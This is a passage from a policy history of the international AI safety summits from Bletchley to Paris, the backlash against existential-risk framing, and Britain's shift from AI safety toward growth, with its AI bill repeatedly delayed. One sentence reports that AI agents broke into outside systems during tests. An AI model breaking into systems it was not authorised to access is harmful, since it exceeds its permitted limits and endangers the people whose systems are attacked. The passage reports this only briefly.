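Suspicion of the large companies had some basis. Their heads had signed the May statement and met Sunak that month, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft soon formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was funding an organisation that paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He thought the fellows' focus on long-term risk might crowd out other worries and benefit the leading companies. eTrade for all quotes Vice President JD Vance making a similar point in Paris in 2025, when he asked whom safety rules served if a "massive incumbent" requested them. That is a fair question to ask of any lobbyist,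 but a company can profit from a rule that is also necessary, so the answer does not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

Poorer countries had a different problem, which was getting access to AI at all. Only three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were among the 28 at Bletchley. According to the chair's summary, participants noted that developing countries might lack the means to design AI but would still feel its effects, and some ranked access to resources such as data and computing power among the most critical needs. The summary is diplomatically worded and doesn't identify the speakers. Britain responded with an £80 million programme with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others to support AI in Africa (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). Britain alone had put £100 million into its own safety taskforce. The declaration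 has one sentence on the subject, about capacity building and the "development gap".

In December 2023, about six weeks after Bletchley, India hosted ministers from the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 members. Deepak P describes their declaration as more "pro-innovation" than Bletchley's and worded as a balance between innovation and safety. It still put "safe" first among the adjectives for the AI it wanted, and its opening paragraph mentioned human rights and privacy. The wish for a more growth-minded text already existed, but the declaration kept the older vocabulary that the New Delhi text of 2026 dropped.

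### How opposed camps rejected the same frame

These critics would have disagreed about almost any bill. The trade unions and human-rights groups wanted more law, applied to systems already in use, while defenders of fast development wanted less. Governments without large AI industries wanted computing power and skills, and might have accepted them from the companies that the unions distrusted. They could all reject existential-risk framing because they needed to agree only that warnings of extinction were speculation and that the companies and donors behind them stood to gain, which left open what a summit should discuss instead.

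The arguments spread easily for the same reason. Spiked, a libertarian British magazine that otherwise has little in common with researchers of algorithmic discrimination, complained in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023) that "weirdos have captured Westminster". It described them with the acronym TESCREAL, which the philosopher Émile Torres and the researcher Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry's present harms, had coined. The term covers a group of techno-utopian beliefs that includes effective altruism (the movement for doing the most good by evidence and calculation) and longtermism (giving priority to the distant future).

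The standard reply is that a government can deal with both kinds of harm. Governments at Bletchley called bias, privacy and accountability "critically important" before they turned to frontier AI. The chair recorded the view that work on these issues and work on frontier risks are "not mutually exclusive", and many participants wanted to tackle both simultaneously. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued that it would be foolish to wait until "the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks, and thought near-term harms just as important. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on algorithms in use today, comes close to this position in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but rejects artificial general intelligence as the sole focus, and complains that longtermists get outsized resources.

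The reply is logically right, and the signatories of the open letter had said much the same. But their complaint was about attention, and the reply is weaker on that point. About 150 people spent two days at Bletchley, where governments left present harms mainly to "existing fora" and wrote a new agenda only for frontier risk. The British could defend that division because the G7, the Council of Europe and others were working on present harms, but it helped people who had lost a job or a loan only if those bodies produced results.

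Later summits offer a rough test of whether the focus on frontier risk had crowded out discrimination and surveillance. If it had, those subjects should have gained space in the summit texts once frontier risk was dropped. They gained a little in Paris, but in New Delhi the terms for both frontier risk and these harms disappeared. Civil-society critics had helped to discredit the focus on frontier risk, but most of what they had asked for left the texts soon afterwards.

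### The word "doomer"

By late 2025 the insult "doomer" had entered American politics. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) examined the claim for Fortune. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and argues that a few donors close to effective altruism, above all Open Philanthropy, have spent more than $1 billion on them. As evidence of the effect on public opinion, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

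The spending may well be that large, but the poll is not evidence of its effect, because China and the United States differ in many other ways. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, "immediate harms", and not about the dangers that the donors discuss. The letter of October 2023 raised similar worries, and its signatories accused the government of being distracted by extinction. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders of both parties accept that AI poses unprecedented risks. It also said that much of its work focuses on technology and science because it believes they have greatly improved human well-being.

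Sacks applied the word well beyond people who fear extinction. He used it to explain away distrust of AI in general, and a label that broad easily covers officials who only test models for dangerous abilities.

### Whether the objections moved the organisers

Unlike the elections and DeepSeek, the backlash came early enough that it could have contributed to the shift. The objections were public by October 2023, and the French summit dropped "safety" from its name between then and May 2024. But the timing is weak evidence that the backlash caused the change. The same objections were public before Bletchley opened and hardly altered its agenda. In May 2024, after another half-year of criticism, ministers at Seoul described severe risks in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley.

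The organisers' explanations are more useful, and in those recorded before Paris they don't mention doomers. Anne Bouverot, the engineer and executive whom President Macron chose to run the French summit, gave an early interview in July 2024. According to Washington AI Network's *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024), she wanted to get beyond "commitments". Someone who wanted stronger safety measures could have made the same criticism of the earlier summits. In French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy* she said that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks" and also everything to help AI towards good outcomes, which is the Bletchley position. The article presents the summit as a way to narrow the digital divide and promote "AI biodiversity". Those aims address the complaints about access and concentration more directly than anything at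 Bletchley did. If the critics influenced the French programme, it was probably by calling for additions like these.

The public attack on existential risk came long after the French had settled the summit's name and themes. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reports that banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais in February 2025 read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and describes a summit that played down "exaggerated anxieties". The organisers were using the critics' language to defend choices they had already made. They also left out any follow-up on the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul to publish before the Paris summit. The backlash is an unlikely explanation for that omission, since people who thought the companies had too much influence had no reason to want them excused from their promises.

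The critique may have had a more direct effect on the wording of the Paris statement. The European Policy Centre reports that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk. But it also objected to mentions of environmental impact and of a role for the United Nations, which many of the civil-society critics would have defended. The delegation's government had taken office only three weeks earlier, so its demands can explain why a phrase is missing from the statement, but not why the summit had the programme it did.

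Commentators who welcomed the result gave the critique a larger role. *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that politicians had been embarrassed to endorse science-fiction fears and afraid to dismiss them, so they used the malleable term "AI safety" to avoid doing either. If so, the critics mattered because they made it respectable to dismiss those fears. A French official who wanted a summit about investment could drop frontier risk more easily in 2025 than in 2023, because unions, human-rights groups and technology investors had all called it a distraction. That seems the most likely effect of the backlash, but officials still needed a motive to drop the topic. The headline of Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) suggests one, the fear of being left behind. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio objected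 that the science showed major risks on a timescale that leaders should take much more seriously.

French planning papers from November 2023 to May 2024 could overturn this judgement. If they show that officials cited the critics when choosing a new name for the summit, the backlash was a cause of the change as well as a convenient justification for it.

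## May 2024: the Seoul summit adds innovation and inclusivity

Three weeks before the Seoul summit, a British government spokesperson told Reuters that the summit's purpose was progress on "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity". *Second global AI safety summit faces tough questions, lower turnout* (Coulter, 2024) also reported that attention had moved since Bletchley from existential risk to the data and electricity that AI consumes. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, which had made frontier risk the subject of the first summit, was still in office.

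The hosts had always called Seoul a "mini summit", a stopgap before a full meeting in France, already postponed until 2025. Coulter found that the European Union's three chief technology regulators were staying away and that the Canadian and Dutch governments did not plan to come. However, Canada's prime minister joined the leaders' video session, and both governments endorsed the ministers' text.

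### How the three goals came together

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, told the other leaders that he wanted to "expand the scope of our discussion" to innovation and inclusivity. The published translation of *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (Yoon, 2024) puts safety first, then innovation through free and open research as a "growth engine", then access to AI regardless of where people live or what they earn. The leaders adopted all three as "interrelated goals", and their ministers gave each one its own section the next day. In the annex to their declaration, the leaders also described safety as a key element of responsible innovation. This was a new argument for safety, because the argument at Bletchley had rested on the danger alone.

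The combination of safety, innovation and inclusivity may have come from the Korean government. Yoon reminded his guests that in September 2023, before Bletchley, his government had published a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles, among them safety, innovation and solidarity. Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yeol said afterwards that Korea had supplied the "unified direction", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*. The British were willing partners. The day before the summit, Sunak and Yoon published a joint article in which innovation came first and safety second, and which advised governments against "excessive regulation on startups", according to The Asia Business Daily's summary, *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*. Its title, "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom" (The Japan Times, 2024), was closer to Bletchley's focus on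 safety.

Above all, Korea wanted international standing. A week after Bletchley, its science ministry announced that hosting the next meeting would make the country a global leader in "normative discussions on AI" (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance*, 2023). At the close in Seoul, the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, hoped for a "Seoul Effect". He also wanted to promote the low-power AI chips that Korean firms make, and in a paragraph on sustainability, ministers encouraged companies to consider "applying low-power AI chips". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* notes that the government's own AI bill had failed to pass before the summit, which cast doubt on Yoon's aim of making Korea the third AI power after the United States and China.

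The second host brought its own interests to the agenda, as the host explanation predicts, but it added subjects without dropping safety. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports the criticism that the added topics diluted what had made Bletchley unique in a crowded field of AI diplomacy, and grants that this criticism "has some merit". The criticism was weaker in May 2024 than it later became, because the safety work at Seoul went further than the work at Bletchley.

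### Leaders on one day, ministers on the next

The summit's two sessions had different participants and agendas. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries (the G7, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the European Union endorsed the Seoul Declaration. Their session was called "Building on the AI Safety Summit: towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the official programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and only some participants had to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises.

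Ministers met in person on 22 May. Their first session covered the work of the AI safety institutes and the interim International AI Safety Report. The second, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, effects on jobs, disinformation and bias. These topics are close to the present harms that critics of Bletchley had accused Sunak of neglecting, so the Seoul summit widened the agenda partly by adding other dangers.

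*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 governments as attending, but 27 countries endorsed the ministers' statement. Nine of the 27, including Chile, Kenya and the Netherlands, are not on the attendance list. Brazil, China and Ireland had signed the Bletchley declaration but did not endorse the Seoul statement. Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

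At Seoul, the smaller group of leaders wrote the more general text, while the larger group of ministers described severe risks in detail. This is only weak evidence against the idea that wider membership weakened the summits' position on safety, because leaders generally leave detail to ministers and the 27 countries in the larger group were far fewer than the nearly ninety at New Delhi.

China did not sign the leaders' declaration because, according to CSIS, the hosts followed the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Chinese representatives took part in the safety discussions there, and the Chinese company Tencent also attended, but China did not endorse the ministers' statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives signed "ministerial and business statements", but China is not on the official list of signatories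 to the ministerial statement. The author may have been thinking of Zhipu.ai, the Chinese developer that joined the companies' commitments.

Beijing seems to have given no public reason. *Seoul session stresses AI safety in declaration* (Yang, 2024), a report on the summit in the state-owned China Daily, does not mention that China had not joined. Beijing probably did not object to the subject, because on 6 May, two weeks earlier, China and France had promised to take effective measures against AI's "potential and actual risks" (Xinhua, *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence*, 2024). China also signed the Paris statement the following February, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025). The obstacle may have been the ministers' preamble, which builds on priorities "discussed on day 1", at a session to which China was not invited. That is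 a guess, and a routine delay in getting approval from Beijing would fit the record equally well.

### What the companies promised

Of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, nine were American, two were Korean, two were from the United Arab Emirates and one each came from Canada, France and China. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out how it will measure severe risks from its models, at what point those risks would be "deemed intolerable" and how it will keep its models below that point. Each company promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below that point, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

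That last promise is stronger than anything a government endorsed at any of the four summits. It was also voluntary, and each company could choose its own threshold, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", so a company that set its threshold high enough would never have to stop. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said in the same release that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, likewise saw them as a foundation for domestic rules.

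The commitments outlasted the summit's other thresholds. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the update note in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

### The network of institutes

The leaders' second result was a statement on cooperation between AI safety institutes, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which they annexed to their declaration. Britain and the United States already had institutes, Japan had launched one in February, and Canada and South Korea had announced theirs. The European Commission's AI Office would do the same job for the EU. The leaders wanted these bodies to make their testing methods compatible. The institutes might also share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor incidents and build evaluations together.

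The leaders had stated in writing only a "shared ambition" to develop the network, though Sunak spoke as if it already existed. The United States planned to convene the institutes in San Francisco later that year, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. By September 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) listed eleven members, the same ten countries and the EU. The network later continued outside the summits under a different name.

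### The promise to define severe risk

The ministers' promise was the summit's most ambitious result and the least certain to be kept. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds for severe risks and on the capabilities that could create such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the French summit.

A threshold of this kind is harder to write than the ones governments already used. American and European rules relied on the computing power used to train a model, and Belfield describes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Officials can count operations before training starts but usually learn what a model can do only afterwards, which is why Belfield treats computing power as a stand-in for danger. The ministers wanted to base thresholds on the danger itself. To judge whether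 a model could "meaningfully assist" someone making a biological weapon, a government needs a test, a score that counts as meaningful and an estimate of how well the safeguards withstand attempts to break them. The ministers' criteria also included a model's limitations and where its makers deploy it, so the same model might be above the line in one product and below it in another.

In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*, Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, explained how the promises by companies and governments fitted together. Companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". She called this "Phase Two" of the safety agenda and said Britain would keep playing the leading role. If both efforts had worked, an outsider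 could have compared a company's threshold with the governments' and seen whether it was too high.

Press coverage made the promise sound firmer than it was. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said in its headline that 27 nations and the EU were to "set red lines", though the article itself said the statement lacked specificity. Ministers gave themselves about nine months for the work, but named no body to do it, no budget and no author for the first draft.

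### What happened to the promise in Paris

The Paris statement contains no thresholds or proposals for them, and it does not mention that anyone had promised them. The ministers who met in Seoul do not appear to have published a joint set elsewhere. France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, had both endorsed the promise.

The closest thing to a forum for it was the summit's working group on governance, which met for seven months with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's chairs, the Indian official Singh and the French official Verdier, sets out its aims. The group wanted to find points of consensus and map the field, from technical standards to public policy, including safety frameworks. A group with that brief was unlikely to produce a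 number or a test for weapons risk.

The final International AI Safety Report, due by the same date, did arrive on time. It had a leader, a government's support and an interim edition to build on, whereas responsibility for the thresholds was shared among everyone involved.

It is unclear whether anyone decided to drop the thresholds. The French organisers might have left them off the Paris agenda, the British might have stopped pushing after their government changed in July 2024, or the 27 might never have started the work. The lack of any public draft best fits the last explanation, although officials may have exchanged papers privately. A French omission would also help explain why no one at Paris had to account for the failure, because only the host could put the item on the agenda.

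### Dating the change of name

The Seoul Declaration already used the new French title, so France had dropped "safety" from the name by 21 May 2024. The table lists that date alongside the events that commentators most often blame for the change.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at Bletchley look forward to more "AI Safety Summits" |
| March 2024 | President Macron puts Anne Bouverot in charge of the French summit |
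| 29 April 2024 | Britain's line on Seoul is "safety, innovation and inclusivity" |
| 21 May 2024 | The Seoul Declaration names the "AI Action Summit" |
| Summer 2024 | Working groups for Paris start on five themes |
| 4 July 2024 | Labour wins the British election |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the American election |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases the model that alarms its American rivals |
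| 10–11 February 2025 | The Paris summit |

Sunak called the British election the day after the leaders endorsed the declaration. A government can anticipate an election, and Trump was already the likely Republican candidate, but there is no sign that French officials chose the new name with him in mind. Nobody could have anticipated DeepSeek's release. That rules out all three as original causes of either the wider agenda at Seoul or the new name.

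The name is weak evidence of the agenda, however. "Action" could have meant acting on the safety promises, and some people took it that way. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, which translated the French title as "Summit for AI Action", read it as a wish for "actionable outcomes". As late as September 2024, Belfield proposed developing international safeguards through the summits and expected them to coordinate a testing regime, with tests every six to twelve months.

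CSIS's analysis of the Seoul summit is better evidence. Before France had published an agenda, CSIS reported that officials had said AI safety would be "only one of five topics". Trust in AI did become one of the programme's five themes, and working groups started meeting that summer, according to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit*. The plan to reduce safety to a fifth of the programme therefore predated all three events.

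Those three events could still have made the change larger. The refusals to sign, the investment announcements and the tone of the speeches in Paris all came after them, and the promise on thresholds lapsed during the same nine months. Even with safety as one of five topics, France could have hosted a serious session on severe risk, and the timing test can't show why it didn't.

The French chose the name between Bletchley and 21 May 2024, probably in the last two or three months of that period. Bouverot took over the organisation in March, according to the French United Nations association AFNU (2025). She had just co-chaired the commission that advised Macron on France's AI strategy. A small group in Paris probably settled the name, since no summit text records any negotiation over it.

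Their reasons are known only from later statements. In July, Bouverot called for "concrete action" in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024). AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* described the summit as "focused on action", which explains little. After the event, CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* interpreted "action" as "AI adoption" and attributed the choice to Macron's wish to convey optimism and opportunity. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, thought Macron hoped to promote French leadership in Europe and beyond.

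Macron's statements in the spring of 2024 support the last two readings. On 21 May, the day of the leaders' session in Seoul, he told technology executives at the Élysée Palace that this was a moment of "strategic awakening" and that Paris would become the city of AI, as Davies (2024) reported for Euronews. He announced new investment in AI and quantum computing at the same event. CSIS also quoted him on an AI "battle" in talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, and took these areas as clues to the Paris agenda. Only governance became one of the summit's five themes. The others included the future of work and AI in public services, which suggests that the organisers also had aims beyond the competition Macron described.

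## July 2024 onward: Britain turns from safety to growth

On 13 June 2024, three weeks after the Seoul summit, Britain's Labour Party published an election manifesto that went further on frontier AI than anything Rishi Sunak's government had proposed. It promised "binding regulation" (LBC, *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants*, 2024) on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Computer Weekly). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sunak's government left AI to existing regulators and relied on voluntary agreements that let the AI Safety Institute test new models before release.

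In February 2024 Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had promised a statutory code that would require AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. He also wanted developers to tell the government before training models above a certain level of capability, and to test them under independent oversight. He mocked Sunak for holding a much-hyped summit while the United States and the EU moved ahead with real safeguards. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* describes the plan as putting the companies' voluntary safety commitments on a statutory footing. The plan would have given legal force to promises like those that sixteen companies had just made at Seoul.

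Labour won the general election on 4 July. Many people expected an AI bill in the new government's programme, which the King read out on 17 July. He said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models (Euronews, 2024). None of the programme's more than 35 bills was specifically about AI, according to Coulter's *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*. The speech kept the manifesto's focus on these developers but no longer indicated when legislation would come.

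### The growth plan and the new name

Nine days after the King's Speech, Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a plan for using AI to raise growth. Clifford had also helped to prepare the Bletchley safety summit as Sunak's representative. The government published his AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 and took up all fifty recommendations. Clifford recommended twenty times as much publicly owned computing power by 2030, "AI growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster, and a new unit to back British AI companies. On the same day, three companies promised to invest £14 billion in data centres and related work.

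In the plan, Clifford advised ministers to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and let it grow, but he also called Britain's "pro-innovation approach" to regulation a strength worth preserving. The Conservatives had used that phrase for their own policy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Navigating the UK's digital regulation landscape*.

Labour wanted to use AI for growth from its first month in office, when Kyle commissioned the plan. That was more than three months before Donald Trump won the American election and six months before DeepSeek's release, so neither event can explain the shift.

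On 14 February 2025, a month after the plan, Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The Paris summit had ended three days earlier without a British signature. The institute would work on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

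Little of what the institute dropped from its remit was frontier safety. It kept its work on weapons and loss of control, and on some social effects, such as people's emotional dependence on chatbots. It gave up the ordinary harms that Deepak P had accused it of neglecting. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected in particular to the loss of bias. The government narrowed the institute's work towards frontier risk just after the organisers in Paris had widened their agenda at the expense of that risk.

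Kyle said the institute's work would not change and that the new focus would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". He may also have had Washington in mind. Three weeks earlier Trump had signed an executive order demanding AI free from "ideological bias". No published document shows that British officials chose their phrase to match the order, but it fits the American complaint better than any complaint British critics were making about the institute.

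### The bill and the reasons for delay

On 6 November 2024, the day after Trump's election, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. He meant to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding and to turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. So the bill had survived the change of government, and Kyle still intended to introduce it while Clifford's plan was being prepared.

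In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that ministers had delayed an AI bill, planned for before Christmas, until at least the summer. The sources said ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the Guardian reported a delay of at least another year, because Kyle now wanted one larger bill that would also cover copyright.

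Weak growth is the best documented of the reasons given. Official figures released in December 2024 showed that the economy had not grown in the third quarter, and Labour had made growth the first of its "missions". But weak growth explains the Action Plan better than it explains the absence of a frontier bill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that most of the companies a frontier law would bind have their headquarters in the United States or China. A law covering a handful of foreign developers would cost British firms little directly, though it could hurt them if the developers responded by withholding models or investment.

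Ministers wanted the investment, and American technology companies promised Britain about £31 billion during Trump's state visit in September 2025. These promises don't show that a narrow safety law would have put the investment at risk, though businesses do make that argument. Carla Baker of the American security company Palo Alto Networks warned against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness" in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The MPs' committee argued the reverse, that people and small firms will not adopt a technology they don't trust.

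The explanation that Britain changed course to align with Washington rests on anonymous sources, but it fits the dates best. Kyle was still promising an AI law the day after the American election, but within four months the promise had weakened. On 27 February 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer, standing beside Trump in the White House, contrasted Britain's pursuit of AI's opportunities with over-regulation. Kyle made his November promise before the new administration had said what it wanted from allies, so he may not yet have considered how a law would affect relations with Washington.

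Copyright gave ministers a domestic reason for the second delay, enough to explain it without Trump's influence. The government had spent the spring of 2025 fighting the House of Lords over the use of copyrighted works to train AI, and a bill combining copyright with AI regulation let ministers put off both arguments.

### The institute as the new home of British safety policy

The opposite reading is that Britain kept funding frontier safety work after it stopped making speeches about the subject. On this view, the budget is a better guide to British priorities than the summits, because a laboratory of well-paid specialists costs a government far more than a declaration does.

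The funding figures support that. The institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). That puts the British budget at around $80 million. In late 2026 the government announced another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last spending review (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The announcement gives one total for all three purposes, so it is unclear how much of the £500 million the institute will get.

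The institute's output supports this too. In December 2025 it published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which drew on tests of more than 30 advanced models since it was founded. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that its scientists were testing the newest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The MPs who examined the institute that autumn called it an internationally recognised centre of expertise but complained that it had no powers.

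That complaint is the main problem for the reading. The committee found that the institute "is not a regulator". It can't insist on seeing a model before release, learn of every incident, or act when its assessment of a model differs from the developer's. According to the summary of the evidence in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, each company still judges its own models against its own thresholds. The first of the ten gaps the committee lists is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds. At Seoul, British ministers and 26 other governments had promised to work on those definitions.

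Britain depends on others even for access to the models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models before the institute resumed its work. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports the British government's account that the new tests followed work with the developers and the US government. A statutory right to test, which Labour had more or less promised in 2024, would not bind Washington, but it would give Britain something to bargain with, because Britain could make testing a condition of sale.

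So Britain did move much of its safety effort from diplomacy into a technical body. Although the institute can find out that a model is dangerous, Britain lost some of what the summits were for, because the institute can't negotiate with China or commit anyone to a limit.

### Autumn 2026: frontier risk returns, without a bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him at first, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). He later admitted that he had needed persuading to give an AI minister a seat in the Cabinet (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). A government update on AI published on 7 September listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for comprehensive legislation. The government answered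 in November by stressing the role of existing regulators, which had been Sunak's position in 2023.

The minister's statements shifted that autumn. Narayan (2026), in a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to the lawyer John Buyers, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil suit from the owner, which falls short of a ban. The limits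 Narayan cited also don't protect people in Britain from a model trained in California.

By 12 October, after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, Narayan was saying "We will legislate wherever necessary", as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. The proposed measures were changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and water. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any duty to report incidents might fall only on the operators that are attacked.

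In a November report, the business committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a regulator separate from the institute, with power to pause risky training and stop a release. Twelve days later, Burnham gave evidence to the chairs of the Commons committees (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Hackers had just forced the department that pays benefits to take services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools. He then read from a letter the institute had sent him the day before. Its staff believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could come to advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

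Burnham was careful about tone, much as Sunak had been in October 2023. He didn't want "to create a sense that all is doom", and he spent some time on health research and productivity. But in substance his agenda was Bletchley's. He set out four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent checks by experts who might work inside the laboratories, and AI used for good and kept away from bad actors. The principles do not include a power to stop a company. He credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset". Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, noted that the principles echoed his committee's report.

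He plans to have governments agree a "Manchester Compact" on these lines when Britain hosts the G20 in November 2027, five months after the AI summit in Geneva. The founder of the summit series has returned to its original subject, but in an older forum. The G20 has the advantage of a fixed membership that includes the United States, China and India, but the United States is represented by Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

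Labour's 2024 manifesto promised a British law first, but Burnham has since told the committee chairs that common international principles should come before legislation. He accepted that the cyber bill does not fully deal with AI, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports no timetable for a dedicated bill. He has set up and chairs a Cabinet committee on AI, and has asked AI companies to be open and responsible. Two and a half years after the manifesto, the companies' frontier safety commitments to the British government are still voluntary.

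### What the Conservatives would have done

There is little reason to think Sunak would have pressed for AI legislation if he had won in July 2024, since his government had held back from regulating foundation models throughout 2023. In early 2024 his ministers conceded that every country would eventually need AI laws, once the risks were better understood. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that they were drafting a law to make the voluntary commitments compulsory. But a rumoured draft in a government's last months is weak evidence against two years of stated policy, and Labour didn't act even though it had made a manifesto promise.

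Labour and the Conservatives hardly differed on growth. The Conservatives had promised £1.3 billion for computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour cancelled that spending as unfunded in August 2024, then restored the supercomputer the following June. A Conservative government would have faced the same weak economy and the same American president, and Clifford would quite possibly have written much the same plan.

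The change of prime minister more likely made a difference at the summits themselves. Sunak had staked some of his reputation on the series, and his government had claimed the leading role in the work on severe-risk thresholds. Starmer sent Kyle to Paris instead of going himself. A British prime minister who saw the thresholds as his own project might at least have asked publicly what had happened to them, though he could not have put them on a French agenda.

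## September 2024 to February 2025: Europe's fear of falling behind and the Paris summit

On 9 September 2024 the European Commission published a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank. Draghi attributed most of the productivity gap between the EU and the United States to technology, according to Tech Policy Press. Only four of the world's fifty largest technology companies are European, according to Techzine's *European competitiveness under pressure due to overly strict and complex policies*. ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, cited his figures showing that American developers had built 73% of foundation models since 2017 and that American companies received 61% of the world's funding for the main AI start-ups.

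Draghi said that when his team excluded the high-tech sector from the American figures, EU productivity came out slightly ahead. By his description, they did not exclude it from the European figures, so the comparison favors Europe. It still made the point memorably, and he warned that Europe faced "a long agony" if it did nothing.

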